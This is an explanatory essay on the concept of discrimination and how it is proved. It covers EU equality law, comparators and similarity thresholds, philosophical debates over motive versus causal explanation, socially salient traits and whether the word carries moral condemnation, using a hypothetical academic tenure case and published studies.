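# Describing and proving discrimination: from a social concept to a testable claim

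## The difference between calling something discrimination and proving it

In the everyday sense, discrimination means treating some people worse than others because of the group they belong to, and for no good reason. Legal systems around the world forbid it on certain grounds, such as sex, race, religion and disability. Philosophers disagree about what the word means and what makes discrimination wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, the philosopher Moreau wrote in 2010 that few of her colleagues had yet worked on the subject. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists have developed ways of detecting discrimination in records and experiments, and lawyers argue about when a court should accept the results. Anyone can accuse an employer of discrimination, but proving it requires deciding whom to compare with whom, and how much of a difference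 is enough.

*Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an invented case. A university awards tenure (a permanent academic post) based solely on the number of papers a researcher has published. It turns down Clara, who has published twelve, and she files a discrimination claim. Clara is also a mother, and some research suggests that motherhood reduces the number of papers women publish. Her claim may therefore depend on whether she should be compared with a man who also has twelve papers or with one who has the larger number she might have published without that effect.

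Clara's colleagues could mean several things by calling the refusal discriminatory. They may suspect that the committee held her sex against her and would have found a way to promote a man with the same record. They may accept that the committee applied its rule honestly but object to the rule because it counts papers without considering how much time mothers and fathers have to write them. Or they may mean that academic careers in general are unfair to women, without having a particular decision in mind. In each case, they are condemning U as well as describing it. Willemsen, Degn and colleagues (2024) found in *Wrongful discrimination* that English speakers tend to hear a contradiction when someone calls a company's policy discriminatory and adds that it is not morally wrong.

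Researchers have tried to measure the factual side of the complaint about the rule. *The unequal impact of parenthood in academia* (Morgan, Way and colleagues, 2021), the study behind Clara's example, surveyed 3,064 academics in computer science, history and business in the United States and Canada and matched their answers to publication records. To separate the effect of parenthood from those of age and career stage, the researchers gave each childless academic an imaginary date for the birth of a first child, based on the ages at which similar colleagues had become parents. They then compared parents and childless academics before and after the real or imaginary birth. Mothers' output fell in the short term by 17 to 48 per cent, depending on the field. Fathers' output generally did not fall, except in history. The gap between mothers and fathers has narrowed. Among academics whose first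 child arrived before 2000, mothers published 61 to 82 per cent as much as fathers over ten years; among later parents, the range was 76 to 110 per cent.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Parenthood and the Career Ladder* (Cairo, Ivandić and colleagues, 2026) used records covering the whole Danish population and found that one woman in three leaves academia after becoming a mother, and that mothers' chances of tenure fall and stay down. Eight years after the first birth, mothers had 31 per cent fewer publications than fathers, according to *The Motherhood Penalty Hits Women’s Academic Careers Hard*, a news report on the Danish findings in The Persistent. Valentina Tartari, a co-author of the Danish study, came close to the colleagues' complaint when she said that "the way academic performance is measured can amplify these effects" in the Stockholm School of Economics' *Parenthood reduces women's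 likelihood of staying in academia*. *Parenthood and care in academia* (Ruberto, Alesci and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier studies in five small meta-analyses and could not distinguish any of the average effects on publication counts from zero. The earlier studies disagreed so sharply that Ruberto and colleagues consider the averages uninformative, so their result casts more doubt on claims about the general size of a motherhood penalty than on its existence. Clara's colleagues have decent evidence that motherhood often reduces the number of papers women publish, but none about how much it reduced Clara's.

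A tribunal would want something narrower from Clara. If U is in the European Union, the tribunal would apply the national law that implements *Directive 2006/54/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which concerns equal treatment of men and women at work. The directive covers tenure because it applies to selection criteria and promotion at every level of a profession, in public and private employment. Under Article 19, Clara has to establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred, and U then has to prove that it did not. She might show that U gave tenure to men with records like hers, or that its counting rule excludes markedly more women than men. The studies of academic mothers could support the second argument, but she would still have to connect them to U's rule. Her position would be stronger if the committee had marked her down for taking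 maternity leave, because the directive's definition of discrimination expressly includes less favourable treatment related to pregnancy or maternity leave, but has no matching clause for the years of child care that follow.

### Describing and proving

Álvarez and Ruggieri call these two activities describing and proving. To describe a practice as discriminatory is to treat discrimination as a social phenomenon. People who share a social setting recognise that certain groups matter in it, and they object to how the practice treats members of one of those groups. Philosophers call such a group socially salient, meaning that people's perceived membership of it shapes how others treat them across many areas of life. Clara's colleagues all take it for granted that women are a socially salient group. To prove that the practice is discriminatory is to treat discrimination as a modelling problem,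 in which someone states what evidence would support the claim and then gathers it.

People try to prove discrimination outside court as well as in it, so the difference between calling something discrimination and proving it is separate from the difference between ordinary speech and law. An economist, for example, might send employers pairs of invented CVs that are identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's race. Philosophers also dispute how far the lay and legal ideas of discrimination differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some think the law has heavily shaped ordinary moral intuitions about discrimination, while others see two quite distinct conceptions. Álvarez and Ruggieri don't regard proving discrimination as neutral or purely scientific, because whoever builds a test must make a moral judgement about which people count as similar, even if the tester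 expresses it mathematically.

Calling something discrimination and proving it both rely on comparison. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) describes discrimination as the opposite of equality. If equality means treating similar people alike, then discrimination means treating someone worse than a similar person from another socially salient group. This is the comparative conception of discrimination. Clara's colleagues rely on it when they say that a man would have got tenure. EU legislators wrote it into the directive, under which an employer discriminates directly if it treats a person worse, because of their sex, than it treats, has treated or would treat someone else in a comparable situation. Some critics doubt that discrimination needs a comparison at all, and the legal scholar Peter Westen objected that equality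 means nothing until someone specifies in what respect people are equal. To prove discrimination, Clara has to describe the better-treated man specifically, which her colleagues don't have to do when they call the decision discriminatory.

That man is her comparator, and Clara is the complainant, the person whose treatment gives rise to the claim. A comparator can be real or hypothetical: if a bank refuses a loan to a Black applicant, the comparator might be a white customer with the same credit score or, if the bank has no such customer, an imagined one. The protected attribute is the characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, in Clara's case sex. Not every characteristic that holds people back is protected. Weerts and colleagues point out that EU directives do not protect people against worse treatment because of their income, even though such treatment can be a serious moral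 concern.

EU law recognises two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination is worse treatment on the ground of the protected attribute itself, as when an employer fires an employee because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination involves a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. In *Kalliri*, a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the rule required police recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall. It did not mention sex but excluded far more women than men. The classification matters because a defendant can justify direct discrimination only under a few listed exceptions, but has much more room to defend indirect discrimination. Neither form requires the complainant to prove a hostile motive. Weerts and colleagues contrast this with the United States, where disparate treatment, the nearest equivalent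 of direct discrimination, requires discriminatory intent. U's rule mentions papers and not sex, so Clara's natural claim is indirect discrimination, unless she can show that the committee relaxed the rule for men.

With these terms it is possible to say what Álvarez and Ruggieri mean by a modelling problem. It begins with variables. They write *A* for the protected attribute, *X* for everything else the decision-maker may take into account, and *Y* for the decision. For Clara, *A* is sex, *X* is the number of papers and *Y* is whether U grants tenure. Next comes a comparison. The tester looks for a profile, real or invented, that differs from Clara's in *A* and lies close to hers in *X*. Closeness requires a similarity measure, *d*, and a limit, *ε*, on how far apart two people may be and still count as similar. In the standard version of the test the condition is

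*d*(Clara's *X*, comparator's *X*) ≤ *ε*.

The tester then has a quantity to estimate, which Álvarez and Ruggieri call *δ*. If the outcome in question is getting tenure, it is

*δ* = P(tenure, given the comparator's *X* and *A*) − P(tenure, given Clara's *X* and *A*).

This is a difference between two probabilities rather than two actual decisions, because one man's success and one woman's failure could be due to luck. To estimate it, the tester needs multiple decisions about people like Clara and people like her comparator, or strong assumptions about them. The tester also needs a rule for how large *δ* must be to count as evidence of discrimination. Álvarez and Ruggieri leave that threshold to the legal context.

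Clara's case shows how much the earlier choices can determine the result. If U considers only the number of papers, a man with twelve papers has the same chance of tenure as Clara, so *δ* is zero no matter how much data the tester collects from U. The tester would clear U of direct discrimination without addressing the complaint that the paper count itself disadvantages mothers.

### When the accusation and the test disagree

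Before the 1970s, American orchestras auditioned musicians in full view of the committee. Álvarez and Ruggieri describe the orchestra system of the time as male-dominated and openly sexist. Orchestras then began to put players behind a screen, and some laid carpet so that the committee would not hear a woman's heels. The share of women in orchestras rose, but this alone does not prove that committees had been turning women away for being women. More women were entering the American workforce over the same period, and the orchestras might have hired more of them anyway. The economists Goldin and Rouse used audition records and a statistical model to separate the screen's effect from such changes. Álvarez and Ruggieri read Goldin and Rouse's evidence of discrimination as inconclusive. Many people would confidently call the old auditions discriminatory, but an inconclusive result neither proves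 that they were nor shows that the committees were fair.

A claim can also fail because the legal category is narrower than the everyday one. In *Jyske Finans*, a lender required an extra identity check from a customer who was an EU citizen but had been born outside the EU. He might understandably call that discriminatory. The Court of Justice did not consider a person's country of birth inseparable from their ethnic origin, so it held that the check was not direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. The difference in treatment was clear without statistics, and the dispute was over whether it was based on ethnic origin.

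A comparison can also reveal a clear disadvantage that few people would call discrimination. Suppose an employer's files show that applicants born in pink hospitals (the philosopher Arneson's example) receive fewer offers than equally qualified applicants born in hospitals of other colours. Even if the comparison were flawless and the gap wide, hardly anyone outside philosophy would call it discrimination, because the colour of the hospital doesn't affect how people treat one another anywhere else. A gap between socially salient groups is harder to dismiss, but lawyers sometimes do dismiss one. *YS v NK* concerned an austerity measure that cut a type of large pension common in the 1990s. The claimant argued that it put older men at a particular disadvantage. The Advocate General, who gives the Court of Justice an independent opinion before it rules, was not persuaded. She reasoned that if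 the cut affected more men than women, this was in all likelihood because men still earned more and held more of the management posts. Weerts and colleagues take her to mean that the law on indirect discrimination should cover rules that reinforce existing inequalities, which a cut to the largest pensions did not do.

### From accusation to finding

An EU case proceeds in roughly this order. The complainant identifies the treatment she objects to and ties it to a protected attribute, in an area of life that the law covers. She argues either that the decision-maker acted on the attribute itself or that a neutral-looking rule worked against her group. Someone, perhaps her lawyer, an expert witness or the judge, decides what makes two people similar for the purposes of this decision, and finds or imagines a comparator. They then work out how differently the two people, or the groups they represent,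 fare and judge whether the difference is large enough to matter. If the evidence is prima facie, meaning strong enough for the judge to presume discrimination unless the defendant rebuts it, the burden of proof passes to the defendant. The defendant can attack the comparison or, if the claim is an indirect one, argue that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. U might argue that it needs productive researchers and finds them by counting papers. Clara might reply that U could count papers per year of active research instead, since a defendant who could achieve the same aim in a less discriminatory way has to do so.

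## Spelling out what the accusation says

Clara's colleagues and a tribunal could agree on every fact of her tenure case and still disagree about whether U discriminated against her, because they may define discrimination differently. Weerts and colleagues take the comparative conception from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. It compares a person's treatment with that of a similar person from another socially salient group. Their full version also requires that the worse treatment happen for no good reason and be morally objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from a shorter, generic definition: something is discriminatory against a person if and only if it disadvantages them because of some trait they have.

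The generic definition leaves open which traits count and whether the disadvantage has to be unjustified. The longer definition settles both but has no explicit "because of", and an example from Thomsen's *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges* (2015) shows that it needs one. A financier buys a factory with equal numbers of male and female workers and draws lots to decide which half to fire. By chance, every woman loses her job and every man keeps his. The women have fared worse than men in the same position, and the financier may have had no good reason to fire anybody, but they weren't fired because of their sex. Lippert-Rasmussen's own definition includes the "because of", according to *Born Free and Equal?*, a review of his 2013 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. It requires that the discriminator treat someone worse because that person belongs to a socially salient group,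 or because the discriminator believes they do.

### Disadvantage

The disadvantage is usually the easiest part to observe, once the tester has decided what kind of loss counts. If a boss fires a woman for being a woman and she then finds a better-paid job, she may be better off overall, but she has still lost the job she had. Philosophers call this loss a local disadvantage; a global one would leave her worse off in her life as a whole. If a local disadvantage is enough, as Thomsen suggests, Clara only has to show that U refused her tenure, even if she later had a happier career elsewhere.

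Some treatment looks discriminatory even though it seems to leave people better off. An employer might bar women from a job he considers dangerous, for their own good. Philosophers who think discrimination always involves a disadvantage reply that these women lose the authority to decide for themselves. A tester who counted only injuries and earnings would miss that loss.

Direct discrimination may not show in the outcome. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* (2014), Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a homophobic employer who picks a straight applicant over a better-qualified gay one, but has to offer the gay applicant the job when the straight applicant withdraws. Lippert-Rasmussen counts the initial decision as direct discrimination, although a researcher with only the hiring records would see that the gay applicant got the job. On his account, indirect discrimination always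 depends on the outcome.

With indirect discrimination, the tester also has to say what it means for a rule to disadvantage a whole group. Lippert-Rasmussen gives an example in which the best-off 5 per cent of men receive 490 units of some benefit under one rule and all other men receive 90, for an average of 110. Under an alternative rule, every man receives 100. A tester who looked only at averages would report that the alternative disadvantages men, although it leaves 95 per cent of them better off.

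These examples leave open whether the person must be worse off than somebody else or only worse off than they would otherwise have been. The next section discusses this question.

### What "because of" means

Philosophers read "because of" in two main ways. On the motivational reading, the decision-maker must believe that the person has the trait and must treat this as a reason for the worse treatment, though it need not be the only or main reason. An employer who fires a woman of a certain age because she might take leave after a pregnancy may care mostly about keeping the workplace fully staffed, but her sex is still part of his reasoning. The decision-maker could be wrong about whether the person has the trait. He also need not look down on people who have it, so an employer who thought women morally superior to men could still discriminate against them.

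On the explanatory reading, the trait only has to be part of the causal explanation of the disadvantage, whether or not the decision-maker had it in mind. The usual test is whether the disadvantage would have occurred but for the trait, though this test has difficulties that a later section discusses. One objection to the explanatory reading is that a causal explanation can include remote causes. Suppose a landlord turns away a tenant because he dislikes her religion, which she learned from her parents, who learned it from theirs. Her grandparents' teaching helps to explain why she did not get the flat, but it would be strange to say that the landlord refused her because of what her grandparents taught.

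The choice of reading affects what evidence a tester needs. For the motivational reading, the most useful evidence would show how the committee reasoned, such as minutes, emails, remarks to colleagues or signs that it relaxed its rule for some candidates. For the explanatory reading, a tester could work from the decisions alone, if there were enough of them and the tester could rule out other causes.

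#### Implicit bias

Suppose an interviewer sincerely believes that men and women are equally capable, but has an automatic reaction against female candidates that he neither notices nor controls. He marks them down without treating their sex as a reason. On a strict reading of the motivational definition, he hasn't discriminated, which seems wrong to many people. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson replies that a thought can act as a motivating reason tacitly, without the person's awareness. The definition then covers the interviewer, but it also treats conscious and unconscious discrimination as essentially the same kind of act. Critics object that people seem more responsible for discrimination they are aware of.

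The explanatory reading covers this case. The candidates' sex explains their lower marks because it affects the interviewer's judgment, even if he would sincerely deny it. His denial would be relevant evidence on the motivational reading, but on the explanatory reading, a consistent gap between the marks he gives men and women would be stronger evidence.

#### A height rule

Thomsen changes the factory example so that the new owner installs assembly belts that only people at least 175 centimetres tall can use. He fires everyone shorter, which turns out to include all the women. Thomsen checks that this is plausible. If men average 180 centimetres and women 165, each with a standard deviation of about 7, roughly 24 per cent of men and 92 per cent of women fall below the limit. In a workforce divided equally between the sexes, women would then make up about 79 per cent of those fired. In a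 factory with fifteen women and fifteen men, the chance that every woman would lose her job is about 30 per cent.

On the motivational reading, the owner has discriminated against short people but not against women, because he never considered anyone's sex. On the explanatory reading, he has discriminated against women too, since being a woman makes a person much more likely to be too short. Philosophers who accept the explanatory reading can still separate direct from indirect discrimination by tracing how the trait led to the disadvantage. The discrimination is direct if a woman's sex led to the disadvantage through somebody's thought that she is a woman, and indirect if it did so only through her height.

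Eidelson would rather not call the height rule discrimination. He argues that the explanatory reading makes far too many things discriminatory. If a government fails to increase funding for middle schools, for example, the children who lose most will tend to come from groups that are already badly off, but it seems odd to say that the government has discriminated against them. He also thinks that the explanatory reading obscures the central case, in which someone acts out of hostility. His view is compatible with a legal ban on rules like the factory owner's, since the ban could open up opportunities for disadvantaged groups whatever philosophers call the conduct. The school example is less damaging to a definition that also requires the lack of a good reason, because a government may have good reasons to spend the money elsewhere. But it shows how heavily such a definition relies on that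 requirement to exclude cases like this once "because of" covers any causal explanation.

The reason for a height rule matters as well as its effects. An employer who wants to keep women out might choose a height limit because it will exclude most of them. Lippert-Rasmussen classifies this as direct discrimination, with height only the means of excluding women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others call it intentional indirect discrimination. The rule and its effects could be identical to those in Thomsen's factory, so statistics on who lost their jobs would not distinguish the two employers. A tester would have to find out why each of them adopted the rule.

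#### Perfect proxies

A proxy is a characteristic that stands in for another one. Height is an imperfect proxy for sex, because some women are tall and some men are short. If every woman were below the height limit and every man above it, height would be a perfect proxy. An employer could then apply the rule without thinking about sex, and the result would be the same as if he had fired all the women for being women. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025), argue that some clear cases of discrimination fit neither of the usual categories. They propose a third, non-direct discrimination, and apply it to important types of algorithmic discrimination and to some cases of implicit bias.

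EU law deals with some proxies without a third category. As Weerts and colleagues explain, treating someone worse because of a characteristic "inseparably linked" to a protected attribute can count as direct discrimination, and pregnancy is the standard example. Pregnancy is an imperfect proxy for sex because most women are not pregnant at any given time, so an employer who fires pregnant staff will still keep many women. The legal test depends on how closely the characteristic is tied to the attribute, and measuring how well pregnancy predicts sex across a workforce would give a misleadingly low figure for that link.

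*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), which concerns decisions by algorithms, distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. Roughly, a tester has to show that a characteristic can stand in for the protected attribute and that the decision relied on it in that way. The paper count U relied on would be a weak proxy for sex. Motherhood may reduce it, but a long list of publications is little evidence of whether a researcher is a man or a woman. To show that U's rule disadvantaged her because of her sex, Clara will probably need the explanatory reading, unless the committee revealed a motive.

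### Which traits count

On the least restrictive view, discrimination can be based on any trait. A restaurant owner who turns away Scorpios discriminates against them, because a customer's star sign has nothing to do with whether the customer can pay. Some philosophers defend this view by saying that a trait can be a basis for discrimination whenever it is irrelevant to the decision-maker's goal. But an employer who hires only relatives, or who tosses a coin between applicants, relies on something irrelevant to the job, and neither practice seems best described as discrimination. Conversely, if a restaurant's customers are racist, a waiter's race may become relevant to the owner's profits, yet refusing to hire him because of it still looks discriminatory.

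Restricting the list to traits that people cannot change would exclude the coin toss, but it would also exclude religious belief and marital status, and people plainly do discriminate on those grounds. Lippert-Rasmussen instead requires the trait to be socially salient, which excludes both freckles and birth in a pink hospital. An employer who rejected an applicant for having freckles would be acting arbitrarily but would not be discriminating under this definition. Testing whether a trait is socially salient requires evidence from well beyond the disputed decision. Sociologists could supply it, although how many areas of life a trait must affect is partly a matter of judgement. Courts usually rely on the law's list of protected attributes instead.

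A narrower view limits discrimination to traits that mark a disadvantaged group. This fits with how people who worry about sex discrimination mostly have women in mind. But people with low intelligence also tend to be poorer than others, so the view would seem to count a university's use of intelligence in admissions as discrimination, and few people would call it that. The view also implies that a man can discriminate against a woman because of her sex, but a woman cannot discriminate against a man because of his. A definition based on social salience covers both cases, since being a man affects how people treat someone just as being a woman does.

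Degn (2023), in *Discrimination of the People, by the People, against the People*, tested which of the two conceptions ordinary speakers hold. She had 1,487 people, matched to the US population by sex, age and race, each judge one short story. The stories were about an employer who would not consider applicants of one sex, a club that excluded people because of their sexuality, parents who objected to their adult child's partner because of race, and a parent who complained and joked about parents of the other sex. Each story had a classic version, with a member of the majority as the possible discriminator, and a version with the roles reversed. Degn counted a usage as ordinary if at least half of the respondents shared it. In each of the eight versions, more than half agreed that the act was discriminatory, so she concluded that ordinary American usage is symmetric.

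That conclusion seems sound for the cases she chose, but respondents also read in the hiring story that the employer mildly disliked employing people of that sex. Agreement with the classic version averaged 6.52 on a seven-point scale. A separate study of 2,024 Danes by Degn and several colleagues included a comparable case about promotion that gave only the outcome, with no hint of the decision-maker's attitude. The average there was 2.73 on a five-point scale, which is slight disagreement. Degn suggests that the missing attitude may explain part of the difference, although Danes may also use the word "discrimination" more cautiously than Americans, or regard a missed promotion as less serious than a missed job. If the attitude matters that much, ordinary speakers lean towards the motivational reading and may not recognise a purely statistical finding as discrimination.

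Other research suggests that people expect discrimination to run in one direction even if they accept that it can run in the other. In the typical picture, according to the online magazine In-Mind, a member of a high-status group discriminates against a member of a low-status one. The magazine cites a 2013 study by Simon and colleagues, according to which Black people hold this picture more than white people do. *Definitional boundaries of discrimination* (Greenland, 2022) reports that members of racial majorities are more likely than members of minorities to define racism narrowly, which makes them less likely to see a given event as discrimination. Jurors or newspaper readers may therefore disagree about a case because they belong to different groups. Philosophers at Aarhus University are examining, in a current project called *WP2*, whether asymmetry is a necessary condition of discrimination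 or only makes people more inclined to use the word.

Philosophers who accept symmetry for direct discrimination often reject it for indirect discrimination. On the prevailing view, a neutral rule discriminates indirectly only if the disadvantage it causes is suitably related to past direct discrimination against the same group. If a fire department once excluded women because it assumed they were unfit, and now dismisses anyone below a certain height, that history helps make the height rule discriminatory. A strict version of this view requires the same organisation to have committed the earlier discrimination, while a looser one counts discrimination by anyone. A tester would then need historical evidence as well as figures on who is losing jobs now. In his later work, Eidelson rejects the historical requirement and holds that the worst-off groups can suffer indirect discrimination however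 they came to be badly off.

### Whether the word already condemns

Weerts and colleagues' definition describes discrimination as morally objectionable, so under it, establishing that U discriminated requires establishing that U did something objectionable. Philosophers who take the moralised view accept this consequence. Lena Halldenius, for example, holds that any action correctly described as discrimination is also correctly described as unfair. "Wrongful discrimination" would then be redundant, like "unlawful crime".

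Eidelson defends the descriptive view, on which calling an act discriminatory leaves open whether it was wrong. He worries that philosophers who build morality into the definition will do so without noticing. They may decide, for example, that rejecting people with freckles isn't discrimination because it doesn't strike them as very wrong, and then present this as a point about what the word means. With a neutral definition, they would have to state and defend the moral judgement separately.

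Lippert-Rasmussen's position lies between these views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts an act as discriminatory only if it belongs to a widespread pattern of similar acts and is harmful or disrespectful because of that pattern. He calls meeting this definition "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness", which is a weaker claim than the one Weerts and colleagues attribute to him. A tester using his definition would need evidence of the pattern and its effects, and could then presume, but not prove, that the act was wrong.

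Willemsen and colleagues treated the dispute as a question about English usage. They searched a large collection of news articles published since 2010 for adjectives that writers join to "discriminatory" with "and", assuming that people usually pair words of similar tone. They then scored the twenty most frequent adjectives using a dictionary of ratings from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The weighted average was −0.512 for "discriminatory" and 0.109 for "selective", which has a similar descriptive meaning.

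Willemsen and colleagues also traced how the use of "discrimination" changed over two centuries. In the early nineteenth century, American writers often praised it. One magazine admired the "nice discrimination" with which an author had summed up a preacher's qualities in 1846. "Unjust discrimination" and "unfair discrimination" became common from the 1860s, then declined sharply from the 1930s, when people wrote mostly about "racial discrimination". Willemsen and colleagues think writers stopped adding "unjust" because readers already understood it. This is plausible, but word counts can't quite establish it. A word may appear alongside negative words because the things it describes are usually bad, so a defender of the descriptive view could accept all of these findings.

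For that reason the researchers also ran experiments in which 1,019 English speakers rated, from 1 to 9, how far a sentence contradicted itself. Some participants read that a corporation's policy or somebody's behaviour was discriminatory "but it is not morally wrong"; others read a sentence in which the speaker called it discriminatory but denied saying anything negative at all. For policies, the average rating was 6.02 when the speaker denied moral wrongness and 6.19 when the speaker denied any negative judgement, both clearly above the midpoint of 5. For behaviour, the average was 5.69 when the speaker denied any negative judgement, but only 5.05 when the speaker denied moral wrongness, which was not significantly above the midpoint. The comparison words "selective", "preferential" and "differential" all scored lower, although nearly half of the people who saw "differential" had trouble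 understanding it.

The second experiment, with 1,256 participants, replaced "differential" with a wider range of words. These were the average contradiction ratings:

| Word in the sentence | Speaker denies moral wrongness | Speaker denies saying anything negative |
|---|---|---|
| unexpected, new, common | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| selective | 2.46 | 2.56 |
| unfair, disrespectful, offensive | 3.81 | 6.94 |
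| discriminatory | 6.00 | 6.16 |
| racist, sexist, homophobic | 7.23 | 6.26 |

People were fairly comfortable with the idea that something could be unfair, disrespectful or offensive without being morally wrong, but much less comfortable when the word was "discriminatory". This is good evidence that the word usually carries a moral judgement. Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel", thick concepts.

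Willemsen and colleagues go further and conclude that "discrimination is wrongful" is a tautology. An average of about 6 out of 9 seems too low to support that. Individual answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a fair number of participants must have heard little or no contradiction. The weak result for behaviour also remains unexplained. The researchers say the difference between policies and behaviour disappeared in the second experiment, but the statistic they cite is identical to the one from the first experiment, where the difference was significant. The same four researchers have another article, "Discrimination as a Thick Concept", forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Ergo*.

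Philosophers also disagree about how much ordinary usage should count. Degn says that they should keep to the ordinary concept until someone shows that it is defective, a presumption she calls squatter's rights. Godman (2025), in *On the Very Concept of Discrimination*, regards thick concepts such as discrimination and democracy as still unsettled. A definition might be worth changing even if most people use it, for instance because a neutral one would make disagreements easier to locate.

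### Why data cannot settle "for no good reason"

Most of the definition can be tested empirically. People will disagree about which disadvantage to measure or what kind of "because" to look for, but once they settle that, evidence can in principle show whether those conditions hold. Evidence also matters to the requirement that there be no good reason, but cannot settle it alone.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case, an employer required a high-school education and a satisfactory score on an aptitude test. These requirements disqualified Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants, because Black applicants had long attended segregated schools. Lippert-Rasmussen recounts that the requirements were also unnecessary for doing the work satisfactorily. Once these facts were established, the moral question was easy, because the employer had little to justify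 the harm to Black applicants.

Indirect discrimination is harder to establish when a rule does some good. Suppose that taller firefighters are somewhat better at the job, and that a fire department therefore dismisses anyone under five feet ten. Researchers could estimate how much the rule improves fire safety and how many women lose their jobs because of it. More data would make both estimates more precise, but it would not show how many job losses a given improvement in safety justifies. If the improvement does justify the losses, some philosophers would say that the rule isn't indirectly discriminatory, and others that it is discriminatory but justified. Two statisticians with the same figures could therefore disagree about whether they had found discrimination, even if they agreed that the department should keep the rule.

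A reason can also be factually correct without being good. A survey might confirm that a restaurant would lose racist customers by hiring a Black waiter, so the owner's forecast of lower profits would be accurate. Most people would still say that the owner should hire him. By contrast, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks hospitals can justly give younger patients priority for organ transplants, since older patients have already had more years of life. Hospital records could establish each patient's age, but not whether it is fair to count it against them.

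Lippert-Rasmussen argues that direct discrimination can be morally justified. He imagines a country that will fall into civil war unless its established church refuses to appoint women to religious offices. Preventing the war matters more than equality in church appointments, he says, but the church still discriminates directly against the women it turns away. A neutral rule that disadvantaged women but prevented the war would not be discrimination on his account, because such a rule is discriminatory only if the disadvantage it causes is disproportionate. If he is right, a tester can look for direct discrimination without first deciding whether it was justified, but has to make a moral judgement before calling a neutral rule discriminatory.

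A tester who wanted to avoid that judgement could adopt a descriptive definition and report only that U's counting rule disadvantages women because of the effects of motherhood. Eidelson would approve of keeping the moral question separate, though he would not want to call the rule discriminatory. If the tester did call it that, most readers would probably take the word as a condemnation, as many participants in Willemsen and colleagues' experiments did. It would be clearer to report the size of the gap and its likely cause, and then argue openly about how many good researchers a university may turn away for a rule that is easy to apply.

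## Deciding whether discrimination needs a comparison

Suppose a state runs schools for white children and none for Black children. Andrew Altman discussed this case in an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on discrimination. If the state owes every child an education, it wrongs the Black children by leaving them without one, whatever it does for anybody else. But it also discriminates against them, and that wrong depends on how it treats the white children. Even a state that owed nobody an education would discriminate if it offered one only to white children.

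Altman concludes that discrimination imposes a relative disadvantage, which can exist even if the person gains something. In the early twentieth century, Harvard had a quota on Jewish students. Jewish applicants still had a valuable chance of winning a place, but this was discrimination because Christian applicants had a better chance. A difference in treatment isn't enough to make something discrimination. Under segregation, southern states treated Black and white people differently from each other, but it is implausible that they were discriminating against both.

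Lippert-Rasmussen offers another argument for the comparative conception. Someone accused of discrimination can reply, "I would have treated anyone else at least as badly in that situation". If he can show that this is true, the accusation fails, even though he may have behaved terribly. A liar, by contrast, can't defend himself by pointing out that he lies to everyone.

### What the comparison is for

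These examples can support three different claims. The first is that, by definition, an act is discrimination only if the discriminator treats, or would treat, someone else better. The second is that discrimination is wrong because it treats people unequally. The third, and most modest, is that evidence of how other people fared helps to show why the complainant fared badly. Someone could accept the third claim and reject the first two, just as a doctor can use a high temperature to diagnose an infection without defining infection as a high temperature.

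The claims about definition and explanation are more closely connected. Lippert-Rasmussen and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is the folk concept of discrimination?* that if discrimination can occur without unequal treatment, unequal treatment can't be what makes discrimination as such wrong. The reverse doesn't follow, because comparison could be part of the definition even if the wrong lay in the harm to the victim or in the discriminator's disrespect. In *Can Employers Discriminate without Treating Some Employees Worse Than Others?*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses "Simple View" for the idea that discrimination requires a third party whom the discriminator treats better in a similar situation. He associates this view with relational egalitarianism, which holds that people should relate to one another as equals.

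The legal scholar Denise Réaume objects that if inequality were all that mattered, admitting Black children to a state's schools and closing the schools to everyone should be equally attractive remedies. Yet people who are denied the vote ask to vote, not for elections to be abolished. Altman replies that they know which remedy would leave them better off. Abolishing elections would wrong everyone, but it would not be discrimination.

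Altman's reply defends the definition better than it defends the explanation. If everyone is entitled to vote, much of the excluded people's complaint may be that they lost something they were owed anyway. Closing a service to everyone can also be discriminatory. Suppose a town shuts its library because the council would rather have no library than let Black residents use it. A tester who compared Black and white residents afterwards would find that neither group could borrow books. The tester would have to ask what the council would have done if the people seeking admission had been white to detect the discrimination.

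### When there is nobody to compare with

If an employer whose staff are all women fires one of them because she is a woman, he seems to have discriminated against her, even though he hasn't treated any man better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher John Gardner compares her with herself: she is worse off than she would have been if she were a man. Philosophers call this an intrapersonal comparison, as opposed to an interpersonal comparison between different people.

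In *Discrimination: the Good, the Bad, and the Wrongful* (2018), Gardner imagines that Robinson Crusoe refuses to work with Friday, the only other person on the island, because Friday is Black. Gardner counts this as discrimination even though Crusoe has no white person to favour. He notes that British law doesn't require an actual comparator either, since the Equality Act 2010 covers treating someone less favourably than one "treats or would treat others".

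Gardner uses the imaginary white Friday mainly to find out Crusoe's reason. He says that asking whether Crusoe would have worked with Friday if Friday were white is nearly the same as asking whether Crusoe refused because Friday is Black. Crusoe's reason makes the refusal discriminatory. Gardner still defines discrimination as treating someone "differently", so his definition includes a hypothetical comparison, but it depends mostly on the discriminator's reason.

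Gardner says "near enough" because the two questions can have different answers. He cites *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, a 1990 British case about a council that let people of state pension age swim for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. He would have swum for free if he had been a woman, but the council charged him because he was below pension age. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that the council had directly discriminated on grounds of sex.

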